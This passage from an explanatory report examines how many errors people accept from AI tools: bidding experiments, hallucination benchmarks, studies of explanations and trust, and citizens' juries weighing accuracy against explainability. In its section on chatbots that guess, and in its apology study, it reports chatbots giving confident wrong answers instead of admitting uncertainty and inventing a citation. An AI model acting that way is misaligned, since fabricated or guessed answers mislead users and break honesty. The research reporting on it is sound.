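where *r* is the price. The gain is largest when *b* equals *v*. The formula also shows that small mistakes are cheap, since a bid that is 10 cents too high or too low costs only 1 cent per task. The method rewards honesty, but it hardly punishes people for being careless.

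### Six cents instead of twenty

The last column of the table gives the error rate at which a risk-neutral user would have made the same bid as people did. Such a user cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to keep failing at the rate shown in the demonstrations.

| Error rate in the demonstrations | Average bid | Risk-neutral bid | Error rate that would justify the average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
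| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 | 46% |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 | 52% |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 | 58% |

People who saw more errors bid less, and the drops from 10% to 30% errors and from 30% to 50% were both statistically significant. But between 10% and 50% errors, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while a risk-neutral user's bid would fall by 20. People who had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would fail almost half the time. If all prices were equally likely, their average bid would buy 54% of the turns on offer, compared with 90% for the risk-neutral user. For the tool that failed half the time, the figures are 42% and 50%, so people missed far more turns by underbidding for the better tool.

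Risk aversion can explain why the bids are low, but not why they differ so little. Someone who minds losing a cent twice as much as they enjoy winning one would pay at most the price *b* that satisfies *p*(50 − *b*) = 2(1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is their chance of success. This gives bids of 41, 27 and 17 cents at error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, a fall of 24 cents, which is larger than the fall in the benchmark. To match the actual average bids, losses would have to count almost eight times as much as gains at a 10% error rate, but only 1.4 times as much at 50%.

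People may also have reasonably doubted that the demonstrated error rate would apply to them, because they now had to write the prompts. Someone who expected their own prompts to work only 60% as often as the demonstrated ones would bid 27, 21 and 15 cents at error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The first bid matches the real one, but the drop from 10% to 50% is twice as large as in the real bids. The effort of writing a prompt would lower all three bids by about the same amount, so it can't explain the small difference between the real bids either.

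The bids make more sense if people gave ten demonstrations much less weight than what they already believed. A risk-neutral person who expected a success rate of 39% beforehand, and gave that belief 70% of the weight, would bid exactly 27, 24 and 21 cents. That weight is equivalent to about 23 demonstrations, which could be reasonable for someone with experience of similar tools, though 39% is a pessimistic expectation. The exact fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three averages lie on a straight line and many explanations produce a straight line.

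Some people may have misunderstood the bidding. Participants had a short tutorial and none described being confused, but people who misunderstand a rule often don't know it. Others may have understood it and decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. With all prices equally likely, someone who bid the average amount lost only about 3 cents per task compared with the benchmark at a 10% error rate, and a fifth of a cent at 50%. Suppose seven in ten people ignored the demonstrations and bid 25 cents on average, the middle of the scale, while the rest bid like the risk-neutral user. The averages would then be 31, 28 and 25 cents, the same 6-cent fall as in the real bids.

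The most likely explanation seems to be some combination of people's doubt about their own prompts, their prior opinions of AI, and carelessness. To separate these, the researchers could have asked people, before they bid, to estimate their chance of success on each diagram. The researchers did ask how many attempts each diagram would take, but the answers don't give the chance that a single prompt would succeed.

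### Too little credit for accurate tools

People could also have believed the error rates and still given them too little weight. In gambling, people are known to overreact to small probabilities and underreact to large ones. Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* that users will therefore rely too much on inaccurate assistance and too little on accurate assistance. They found both tendencies when they reanalysed data from an earlier experiment.

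The same pattern would shrink the differences between the bids for diagrams. On the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gambling choices in 1992, people treat a 90% chance like 71%, a 70% chance like 53% and a 50% chance like 42%. The bids would then be 36, 27 and 21 cents, which is close to the real averages for the two less accurate tools but 9 cents too high for the most accurate one. On this curve, people overrate only tools that are right less than about a third of the time, and Anthis and colleagues tested no tool that inaccurate.

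An experiment with an AI lie detector also suggests that people make too little use of accurate tools. PsyPost reports that people who used a version that was 90% accurate told lies from truths only 76% of the time, while people who used a version that was 54% accurate did so 57% of the time. Overruling about 18% of the more accurate version's verdicts, regardless of whether they were right, would be enough to cause the 14-point drop from 90% to 76%. However, people were especially likely to overrule the AI when it said that someone was lying, so some of them may have been reluctant to accuse anyone, however accurate they thought the AI was.

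*How Accurate Does It Feel?* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people trusted a system more if it was advertised as highly accurate. The claim mattered less once they saw the system perform worse than advertised.

### No sign of a threshold

The average bid fell by about 3 cents at each step, from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%. A sharp drop at either step would have suggested that most people had a similar maximum acceptable error rate in that range. Individuals could still have limits, because the average would also fall smoothly if some people gave up on a tool at 15% and others at 25%, 35% or 45%. Finding those limits would require bids from each person at several error rates, but each participant in this experiment saw only one.

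If bids kept falling steadily at the same rate, people would still pay 13 or 14 cents for a tool that always fails, which is worth nothing. Bids must therefore fall faster somewhere above a 50% error rate, unless people don't believe that a tool that has failed ten times will fail again.

Bids may also drop sharply between error rates of 0% and 10%. As in the handwritten-digit experiments, nobody saw a tool that made no mistakes, so the first error may lower bids more than the next four. A single failure would cut the tool's value nearly in half if people would bid close to 50 cents for a flawless one, but would make almost no difference if they would bid only 28 cents.

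Cutting the error rate from 50% to 10% makes each turn worth 20 cents more to a risk-neutral user, but people who judge the tool from ten examples would pay only about 6 cents more. A company that sells such a tool has less reason to pay for the improvement if it can't persuade people that the tool has improved.

### Failures on easy diagrams

Generative AI can fail at things people find simple and succeed at things they find hard. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. Compared with hard errors, easy errors could raise bids by about 1 cent or lower them by as much as about 3 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so making errors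 on easy diagrams instead of hard ones could matter about as much as making two more errors.

The sentence-sorting experiment in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* found a clearer effect. People checked whether a program had correctly labelled sentences as descriptions of a jacket or a laptop. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy to label, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either. The program made 8 mistakes, and each group of 45 people saw them on different kinds of sentence.

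| Where the program's 8 mistakes fell | Answers people agreed with | Accuracy as people perceived it | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 5.49 |
| Sentences that could be either | 86% | 78% | 5.87 |

The true accuracy was 73% in all three groups. Perceived accuracy differs by 12 points between the first and last rows, but the share of answers that people agreed with differs by 22. People overlooked many of the mistakes on ambiguous sentences, often because they agreed with the program when in doubt, whereas everyone saw every failure in the diagrams. The overlooked mistakes are enough to explain the whole difference in perceived accuracy, so the experiment is not evidence that people penalize a mistake on an easy sentence more than one on a hard sentence once they have noticed both.

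Ambiguous sentences also made a program that labelled every sentence correctly seem less accurate. It seemed 95% accurate when all 30 sentences were easy, but only 82% accurate when some were ambiguous. If users can't tell whether an answer is right, they may suspect errors that aren't there.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that obvious failures lower people's expectations even when people see every failure. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems in 2023. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on problems that people find hard as on easy ones. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve a particular hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and then revised their estimate. A wrong answer lowered their estimates more if the other problem was easy, and a right answer raised them more if it was hard.

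These two effects may explain why the bids for diagrams hardly differed. A tool that fails on three of the ten diagrams and gets the easy ones wrong must get the hardest ones right. People may think less of it for the easy failures but more of it for the hard successes. In the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model of school tests, the two effects cancel exactly, so a pupil's estimated ability depends only on the number of right answers. Even people who judge an AI tool as they would judge a pupil could therefore reasonably bid the same in both groups.

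Strange mistakes do put people off when there are no impressive successes to compensate. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real answers from a parenting advice chatbot, all equally useless but some more understandable than others. The researchers illustrate the difference with a question about which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a bizarre one. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of people chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing bizarre ones. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot (3.3% and 1.3%, or roughly 15 and 6 people).

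Participants also rated the railway detector lower when it missed people in plain view, though those people tended to be closer to the train. In the diagram study, questionnaire ratings of how useful people expect AI to be fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, but bids did not. The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, who bid less for a tool that failed five times if the failures were on easy diagrams. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

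Judging AI like a person can also make people accept too many errors. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned mathematics problems to either an AI or a human over 60 rounds with feedback. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of people chose it for everything at the end. They accepted its 34% error rate on easy problems, although humans had an error rate of 22%. Only 15% of people chose the AI for everything when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

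### At work and in personal life

A wrong diagram cost participants less than 50 cents, but in an office it might reach a client. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) asked people how important it is that their AI tools give accurate results at work and, separately, in their personal life. The survey ran in September 2024 in four English-speaking countries, and 170 people answered both questions.

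| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24% | 9% |
| Very or extremely important | 67% | 33% |
| At least moderately important | 95% | 71% |

People care more about accuracy at work, but the survey asked how important accuracy was, not what error rate they would accept. An accountant might call accuracy extremely important and still use a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, because she checks every figure. Someone who asks a chatbot for film tips might call accuracy moderately important and stop using it after two bad ones. The survey also didn't define "accuracy", so some people may have been thinking of factual errors and others of answers that missed the point of their question. Its categories were broad too, since "work" covers both a surgeon's decisions and a draft of an internal email, and "personal life" covers both health questions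 and playlists.

Another concern is that 130 of the survey's 300 respondents are missing from the comparison. According to the paper, about 14% of answers are missing for each question, which could exclude at most 85 people. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Still, the gap between work and personal life is so large that it would probably remain after correcting for a moderate bias in who answered.

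People who relied more on AI at work were less likely to demand more accuracy there than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy users may have become comfortable with occasional errors, but it is equally possible that people who don't mind errors come to rely on AI more. More people expected losing AI to have a significant impact on their personal lives (34%) than on their work (15%). However, the question about personal life mentioned navigation apps and other everyday software, which people might not have thought of when asked about "AI-powered tools" at work.

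### Chatbots that guess

Leading chatbots differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this "hallucination rate" with 3,000 factual questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In autumn 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

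It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of all answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate is a share of only those questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include the ones it declined or answered in part. If *a* is the share of questions it answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the share of all questions that it gets wrong is

$$(1-a)\,h$$

Two models from the autumn 2026 results show how much this matters. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and one can combine it with the other published figures to calculate the rest:

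| Approximate share of questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini but guesses at most of the rest. Per 100 questions, it gives 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Guessing is better in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar point about programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

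Even the 5% and 22% aren't error rates for everyday use, because *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses questions selected to be difficult for leading models, which answer them without tools. A chatbot that can search the web, or only has to rewrite a letter, should make fewer factual errors. Companies' own figures can be just as hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. The original figure is less than a tenth of what Artificial Analysis measured, so the two can hardly refer to the same kind of cases.

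Despite these errors, more than a billion people use chatbots. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. This shows that many people find the tools worth using, but not that they accept the error rate, because many of them don't know what it is. When Dreyfuss and Raux paid people for accurate predictions about ChatGPT's answers to the mathematics problems, 43% of the predictions put its chance of being right at 100%.

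Many people also use chatbots for free. In the diagram experiment, a free turn would have been worth taking even with a tool that failed nine times out of ten, if writing the prompt took little effort and a failure did no harm. Users can also check the answers that matter, or ask only about things where a mistake is harmless. A count of weekly users includes people who trust a chatbot with recipes but not with medicine doses, and it leaves out people who gave up on chatbots because of their mistakes.

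## Soldier detection, tweets and flat prices: whether explaining changes tolerance of errors

People who trust a chatbot with recipes but not with medicine doses have some idea of where it fails. Designers often hope that explanations will give people such an idea and so make them more tolerant of errors. An explanation could increase tolerance by making a particular mistake look less bad, raising trust in the whole system, or leading people to follow the system's advice more often.

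The error rate someone accepts depends on whether they are willing to use the system on new cases. To raise that rate, an explanation has to affect their trust or reliance, not just make a mistake look less bad. In the digit experiments, explanations led people to rate errors less harshly but had no detectable effect on their trust in the program.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) says that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) report identical correlations for people who checked facts with an AI system's help, but one calls the questionnaire score "trust" and the other calls it "subjective reliance". Experiments that record what people do as well as their questionnaire answers are more informative.

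### Learning why an aid might err

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, an influential 2003 paper, Dzindolet and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make errors, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

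The students' reaction may have been reasonable. Someone who sees an unexplained mistake can't tell whether the aid is broken. If they learn that it sometimes mistakes a bush for a person (an invented example), they can conclude that it probably works well where there are no bushes. But they still don't know how often the aid is wrong, because the same explanation could apply to an aid that makes this mistake on 5% of slides or one that makes it on 40%.

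People may also respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason. A nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one, unless complying had more serious consequences. Weisz and colleagues cite a study closer to AI, by Ehrlich and colleagues, in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

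### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the error rate and the explanation. Participants played the administrator of a company's social media page and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same 15 tweets again, described as "very similar" ones, while seeing a classifier's answers.

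The three classifiers had error rates of 3%, 24% and 97% on test tweets. The worst had learned from reversed labels. Some participants saw only the classifier's answers. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. To check that the influential words did drive the answers, the researchers gave the classifiers only the four highlighted words. The answer matched the one for the full tweet at least 97% of the time with the influential words, compared with 72% to 77% with random words.

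The table shows average trust on a 19-item questionnaire and how often people who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong answer.

| | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 3% error rate | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Trust, 24% error rate | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Trust, 97% error rate | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, 3% error rate | 6% | 36% | 17% |
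| Switched to a wrong answer, 24% error rate | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, 97% error rate | 9% | 7% | 7% |

The error rate affected trust more than the highlights did, and highlights never raised trust. For the best classifier, even faithful highlights lowered it. Without highlights, trust fell by 0.4 points as the error rate rose from 3% to 24%. If that decline was linear, adding highlights to the best classifier lowered trust about as much as raising its error rate to 19% would have. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect humanlike reasoning and are disappointed to see which words the classifier relies on.

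Faithful highlights on the best classifier made people less tolerant of errors, according to the questionnaire, but people who saw them were six times as likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes in their own labels.

The behavioural result rests on few observations. The 286 valid participants were split into nine groups of about 32, and the best classifier gave each person only about one chance to adopt a mistake. So 36% against 6% is something like 11 people against 2. The researchers call this measure ambiguous and want others to validate it. The effect also didn't appear with the classifier that was wrong 24% of the time, perhaps because people who had noticed several mistakes were more careful.

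With faithful highlights, people also corrected their own mistakes only slightly more often. They switched from a wrong label to the classifier's right one 32% of the time, compared with 26% without highlights. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, at these rates the highlights would improve the final labels only for people who mislabel more than about 13% of tweets on their own.

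### Seeing inside a model of flat prices

Highlighted words show only part of how a classifier reaches its answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed some people the complete model and others only its predictions. The model was a simple formula, which 3,800 participants in four experiments used to help them estimate what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. The researchers chose flats for which the two versions nearly always gave the same price, so any difference in behaviour should come from how they presented the model.

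A price estimate can be wrong by any amount, so this task has no natural error rate. The researchers instead tested whether people would notice a very large mistake, using an invented flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which hardly any buyer of such a small flat would pay.

In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. Judging by the test statistics, the difference was small to moderate, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 to 0.4 in the second and fourth. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the formula helped people notice the problem and lower their estimates.

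The third experiment found no such difference, but people in it estimated every price before they learned about the model, so they may already have noticed the strange layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who were warned corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

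The formula did contain the information people needed. The researchers had used its large weight on bathrooms to work out which flats the model would misprice. Participants would have had to make the same inference while also estimating a price, and the warning spared them most of that work.

For ordinary flats, seeing a simple formula didn't make people follow the model more closely, although copying its predictions would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant in the second experiment.

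### Explanations that support right and wrong advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Earlier experiments had often used an AI much more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow it more would have improved their results. This study used AI systems about as accurate as people. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, and about 100 per group completed the work. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beer in one and books in the other, were positive or negative, with an AI that was wrong on 8. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was wrong on 7. Participants earned more for each right answer.

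One group in each task saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a test question. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, based on a test preparation book, and made those for wrong answers as concise as those for right ones and similar in tone.

Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. With beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. In the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong, which offset the gain.

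The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point in accuracy on those 42 would cancel a loss of about 5 points on the 8 it got wrong. If the AI were wrong 35% of the time, as in the law school task, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 1 point. A persuasive explanation therefore does more harm as a system's error rate increases, so it is a bad reason to accept a higher error rate.

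Book reviews were the exception, as explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. An explanation may be less persuasive when people can easily check the answer.

The AI's confidence was more useful than it might seem. Of its 8 errors in each set of reviews, 7 were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Its error rate was thus 28% on those and 4% on the rest. Suppose someone follows the AI on the confident half and judges the other half alone, with the usual 82% accuracy for beer reviews. They would be right 89% of the time, which is what people who saw the AI's confidence achieved. (The match is probably partly luck, because reviews that are difficult for the AI may also be difficult for people.)

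Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure about a review. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their final answers weren't significantly better. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

People's preferences did not reliably predict what helped them. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw this adaptive kind of explanation, with highlights chosen by a human, found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group given explanations was no more accurate.

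### What later research adds

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, so the drop in trust with highlighted tweets is not typical. But greater trust is desirable only if the system deserves it, and this correlation can't show whether explanations help people spot errors.

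The quality of people's decisions is a more useful measure of whether explanations help. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, notes that individual experiments have had conflicting results. When researchers pool the experiments, people do better with an explained AI than without AI, but adding explanations to the AI's advice helps little or not at all. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tend to report larger gains.

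Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research shows that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since the user might otherwise ignore good advice.

In *Show me the evidence*, people saw both an AI's explanation of its verdict and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and they don't establish which came first. Trust may make people less inclined to check, or checking may reveal mistakes that reduce trust. At least one participant described the first pattern: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If this is common,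 the people who trust a system most, and so most need to see its errors, are the least likely to look for them.

### Apologies that explain

Chatbots often explain a mistake only after a user has complained about it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, had 162 people read three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. In one it got the time of a restaurant booking wrong, in another it invented a citation, and in the third it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman interested in engineering. For each mistake, people saw pairs of apologies and chose one from each pair. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged the harm, and an explanatory one gave a cause.

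People preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the booking. They preferred empathic ones for the biased career advice and had no clear preference for the invented citation. In about 12% of the cases where someone rejected an explanatory apology, a reason was that the explanation sounded like an excuse. In another 7%, the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

These preferences concern the handling of a single mistake, so they don't show that an apology would make anyone accept a higher error rate. Every apology also came with a successful correction, which real chatbots can't guarantee. Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time, and people were more willing to after the wrong booking time than after the invented citation or the biased advice. But the researchers didn't ask how this trust depended on the type of apology.

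A careful reader should have reacted differently to the chatbot's different explanations. The chatbot said it got the booking time wrong because it had overlooked a time difference, which suggests that its other answers are fine unless they involve time zones. It said it invented the citation because it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is a reason to suspect all its citations. An honest explanation can therefore be a good reason to tolerate fewer errors, and people who responded to it with distrust may have understood it best.

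### When it is reasonable to tolerate more errors

An explanation that shows people when a system fails can justify using one with a higher error rate. For example, a hypothetical aid looks for soldiers on 1,000 slides, 750 taken in daylight and 250 at dusk. It is wrong on 20 of the daylight slides and all of the dusk slides, an error rate of 27%. Its user is right on 80% of slides in either light.

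| What the user does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 800 |
| Follows the aid on every slide | 730 |
| Follows the aid in daylight and works alone at dusk | 930 |

Someone who doesn't know about the problem at dusk should reject this aid, since it is wrong more often than they are, but someone who does know should use it. The explanation raises the error rate a user can reasonably accept from 20% to at least 27%, and the user makes far fewer mistakes.

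A merely persuasive explanation might make people accept the same 27%, but they would then follow the aid at dusk too and do worse than they would alone. In a survey, the two groups would look equally tolerant.

If the developer knows the aid fails at dusk, it would often be better for the aid to stay silent then. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar, an automatic alert for unusual cases. But developers don't always know where a system will fail, and users may have information that the system lacks. The engineers whom Weisz and colleagues interviewed found real bugs in translated code with the help of highlighting on the parts the model was least sure of. The user of the aid hasn't really become more tolerant of bad advice, though. Only 20 of the 750 answers they follow are wrong, or 2.7%, and the higher figure includes answers they ignore.

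*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) also suggests that explanations can expose errors. In its experiment, people predicted how an AI would classify images. Explanations made their predictions more accurate when the AI was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. Anticipating a mistake is a necessary step towards rejecting it, but doesn't guarantee that people will. The effect varied widely between images, and some explanations made people's predictions worse.

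People often reject algorithms that are more accurate than they are, as in the forecasting experiments, so an explanation that simply persuaded them to follow such an algorithm would improve their results. But it would work just as well for a bad algorithm. Dzindolet and colleagues found that giving a reason increased reliance on the aid even when that reliance was unwarranted. If a system is much more accurate than its users, it would be safer to show them its record and theirs side by side.

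The evidence so far suggests that the usual explanations, which give reasons for the system's answer, work at least partly by persuading people. Information about when to be careful, such as a confidence score or a warning about an unusual flat, has had better results. Telling people in advance what to expect doesn't always help, as the explanation of the email assistant showed.

### An experiment that could separate information from persuasion

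None of these experiments measured the highest error rate people would accept with and without an explanation. Researchers could measure this with the imaginary soldier task, paying people for each right answer and concentrating the aid's errors at dusk. After some practice, each person would choose between using the aid and working alone at several error rates, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. The researchers would then carry out one of these choices, picked at random, to give people a reason to answer honestly. The highest error rate at which someone still chose the aid would be their limit.

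People would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would get no explanation. Another would learn that the aid confuses bushes with people at dusk. The third would read an equally long and plausible reason that doesn't help them predict errors, such as that the aid compares shapes, which can be misleading.

If explanations work only by persuading people, both reasons should raise the limit by about the same amount and make people follow more of the aid's wrong answers. If they work by giving people information, only the reason about dusk should raise the limit, and people who read it should follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations could also do both, in which case the gap between the first and third groups would measure persuasion, and the gap between the second and third the value of the information.

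The groups would have to be much larger than those in the tweet experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 400 people per group, while an experiment with groups of 32 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7. The researchers should also compare what people earn at their chosen limit with what they earn without the aid. If people with an explanation accept a higher error rate and earn less than they would without the aid, their tolerance is unwarranted, however well they think they understand the system.

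## Accuracy against explanation: which one the public gives up

People may want an explanation even if it doesn't help them spot errors, and they might accept a less accurate system to get one. Several researchers have tested this by making people choose between accuracy and explanation. Nearly all the British jurors who considered medical AI gave up the explanation. In a representative survey, Danes gave explanations about four times as much weight as accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the jurors and the Danes had different options.

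### Thirty-six jurors and three systems

A citizens' jury brings together members of the public for several days to hear experts and deliberate on a policy question. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries of 18 people that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors roughly matched the English population and spent five days on the question. They compared three systems:

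- System A, an expert system, is less accurate than human experts, but people can trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), is as accurate as human experts. People know which factors matter to it, but not how.
- System C uses deep learning. It is more accurate than human experts and gives no explanation.

The jurors voted on four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, screening job applications, and a criminal justice task. HERC, a research centre that ran the juries, says that in the criminal justice task AI would decide which offenders are offered a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure.

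| Votes of the 36 jurors | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Consider an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

For kidney transplants, jurors felt patients mainly need to know that they have a match. Someone in a Coventry group discussion said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For stroke diagnosis, they noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reached the diagnosis anyway. In recruitment, an explanation could tell rejected applicants what to improve, and jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted there is always one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and doubted AI could judge whether someone will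 reoffend.

Jurors seem to have valued accuracy most where people agree on the right answer. A high accuracy figure won't impress jurors who doubt that a program's "correct" answers are correct. The seriousness of the decision can't explain this pattern, since a criminal case can also change someone's life.

The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, who could describe what an error means for patients. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be assessed with them. Group discussion or chance also mattered. Both juries had the same witnesses and facilitators, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system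 B.

The votes also don't measure exactly how much accuracy an explanation is worth. A juror who chose C over B for strokes thought the gain in accuracy was worth more than a partial explanation, but might have made the same choice for half the gain. To find the limit, the organisers would have had to repeat the vote with smaller and smaller gains.

### Grounds for appeal

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) examines people's reasons more closely. The researchers held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, using materials inspired by the juries. The scenarios covered stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement. The researchers don't report votes because the voting procedure varied between workshops.

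Some participants saw no need for an explanation if a system was accurate enough. One German participant didn't need to know how a system works as long as it works well in 19 out of 20 cases. Others thought they wouldn't understand the explanation, or that some cases are too obvious to need one, such as a driver running a red light.

Others wanted a way to challenge the result. An American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Several people feared being among the 5% whom a system gets wrong, and one compared it to playing poker. A German participant pointed out that if every employer used the same system, it wouldn't matter whether he sent a hundred applications or a thousand.

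Fear of being in the 5% is, on its own, a reason to choose the more accurate system, because a less accurate one gets more people wrong. It becomes a reason to prefer the explained system only if explanations help people reverse wrong decisions. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of all cases, and explanations lead to the correction of a share *r* of those errors. The error rate that remains is

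$$e\,(1-r)$$

so the explanation is worth *r* × *e* in accuracy, if appeals don't overturn any right decisions. For example, an explained system might be wrong about 15% of job applicants and an unexplained one about 5%. To make the explained system as accurate in the end, people would have to get two thirds of its errors corrected. That may be impossible, because nobody appeals against an error in their favour. If half of the errors let unsuitable applicants through, appeals can recover at most 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the explained system still makes more errors than the other one.

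For a stroke, *r* is close to zero because treatment can't wait for an appeal. This fits the jurors' votes. Appeals may also be possible without explanations. One American chose the most accurate system for credit scoring, provided they could still appeal the score and discuss it with someone.

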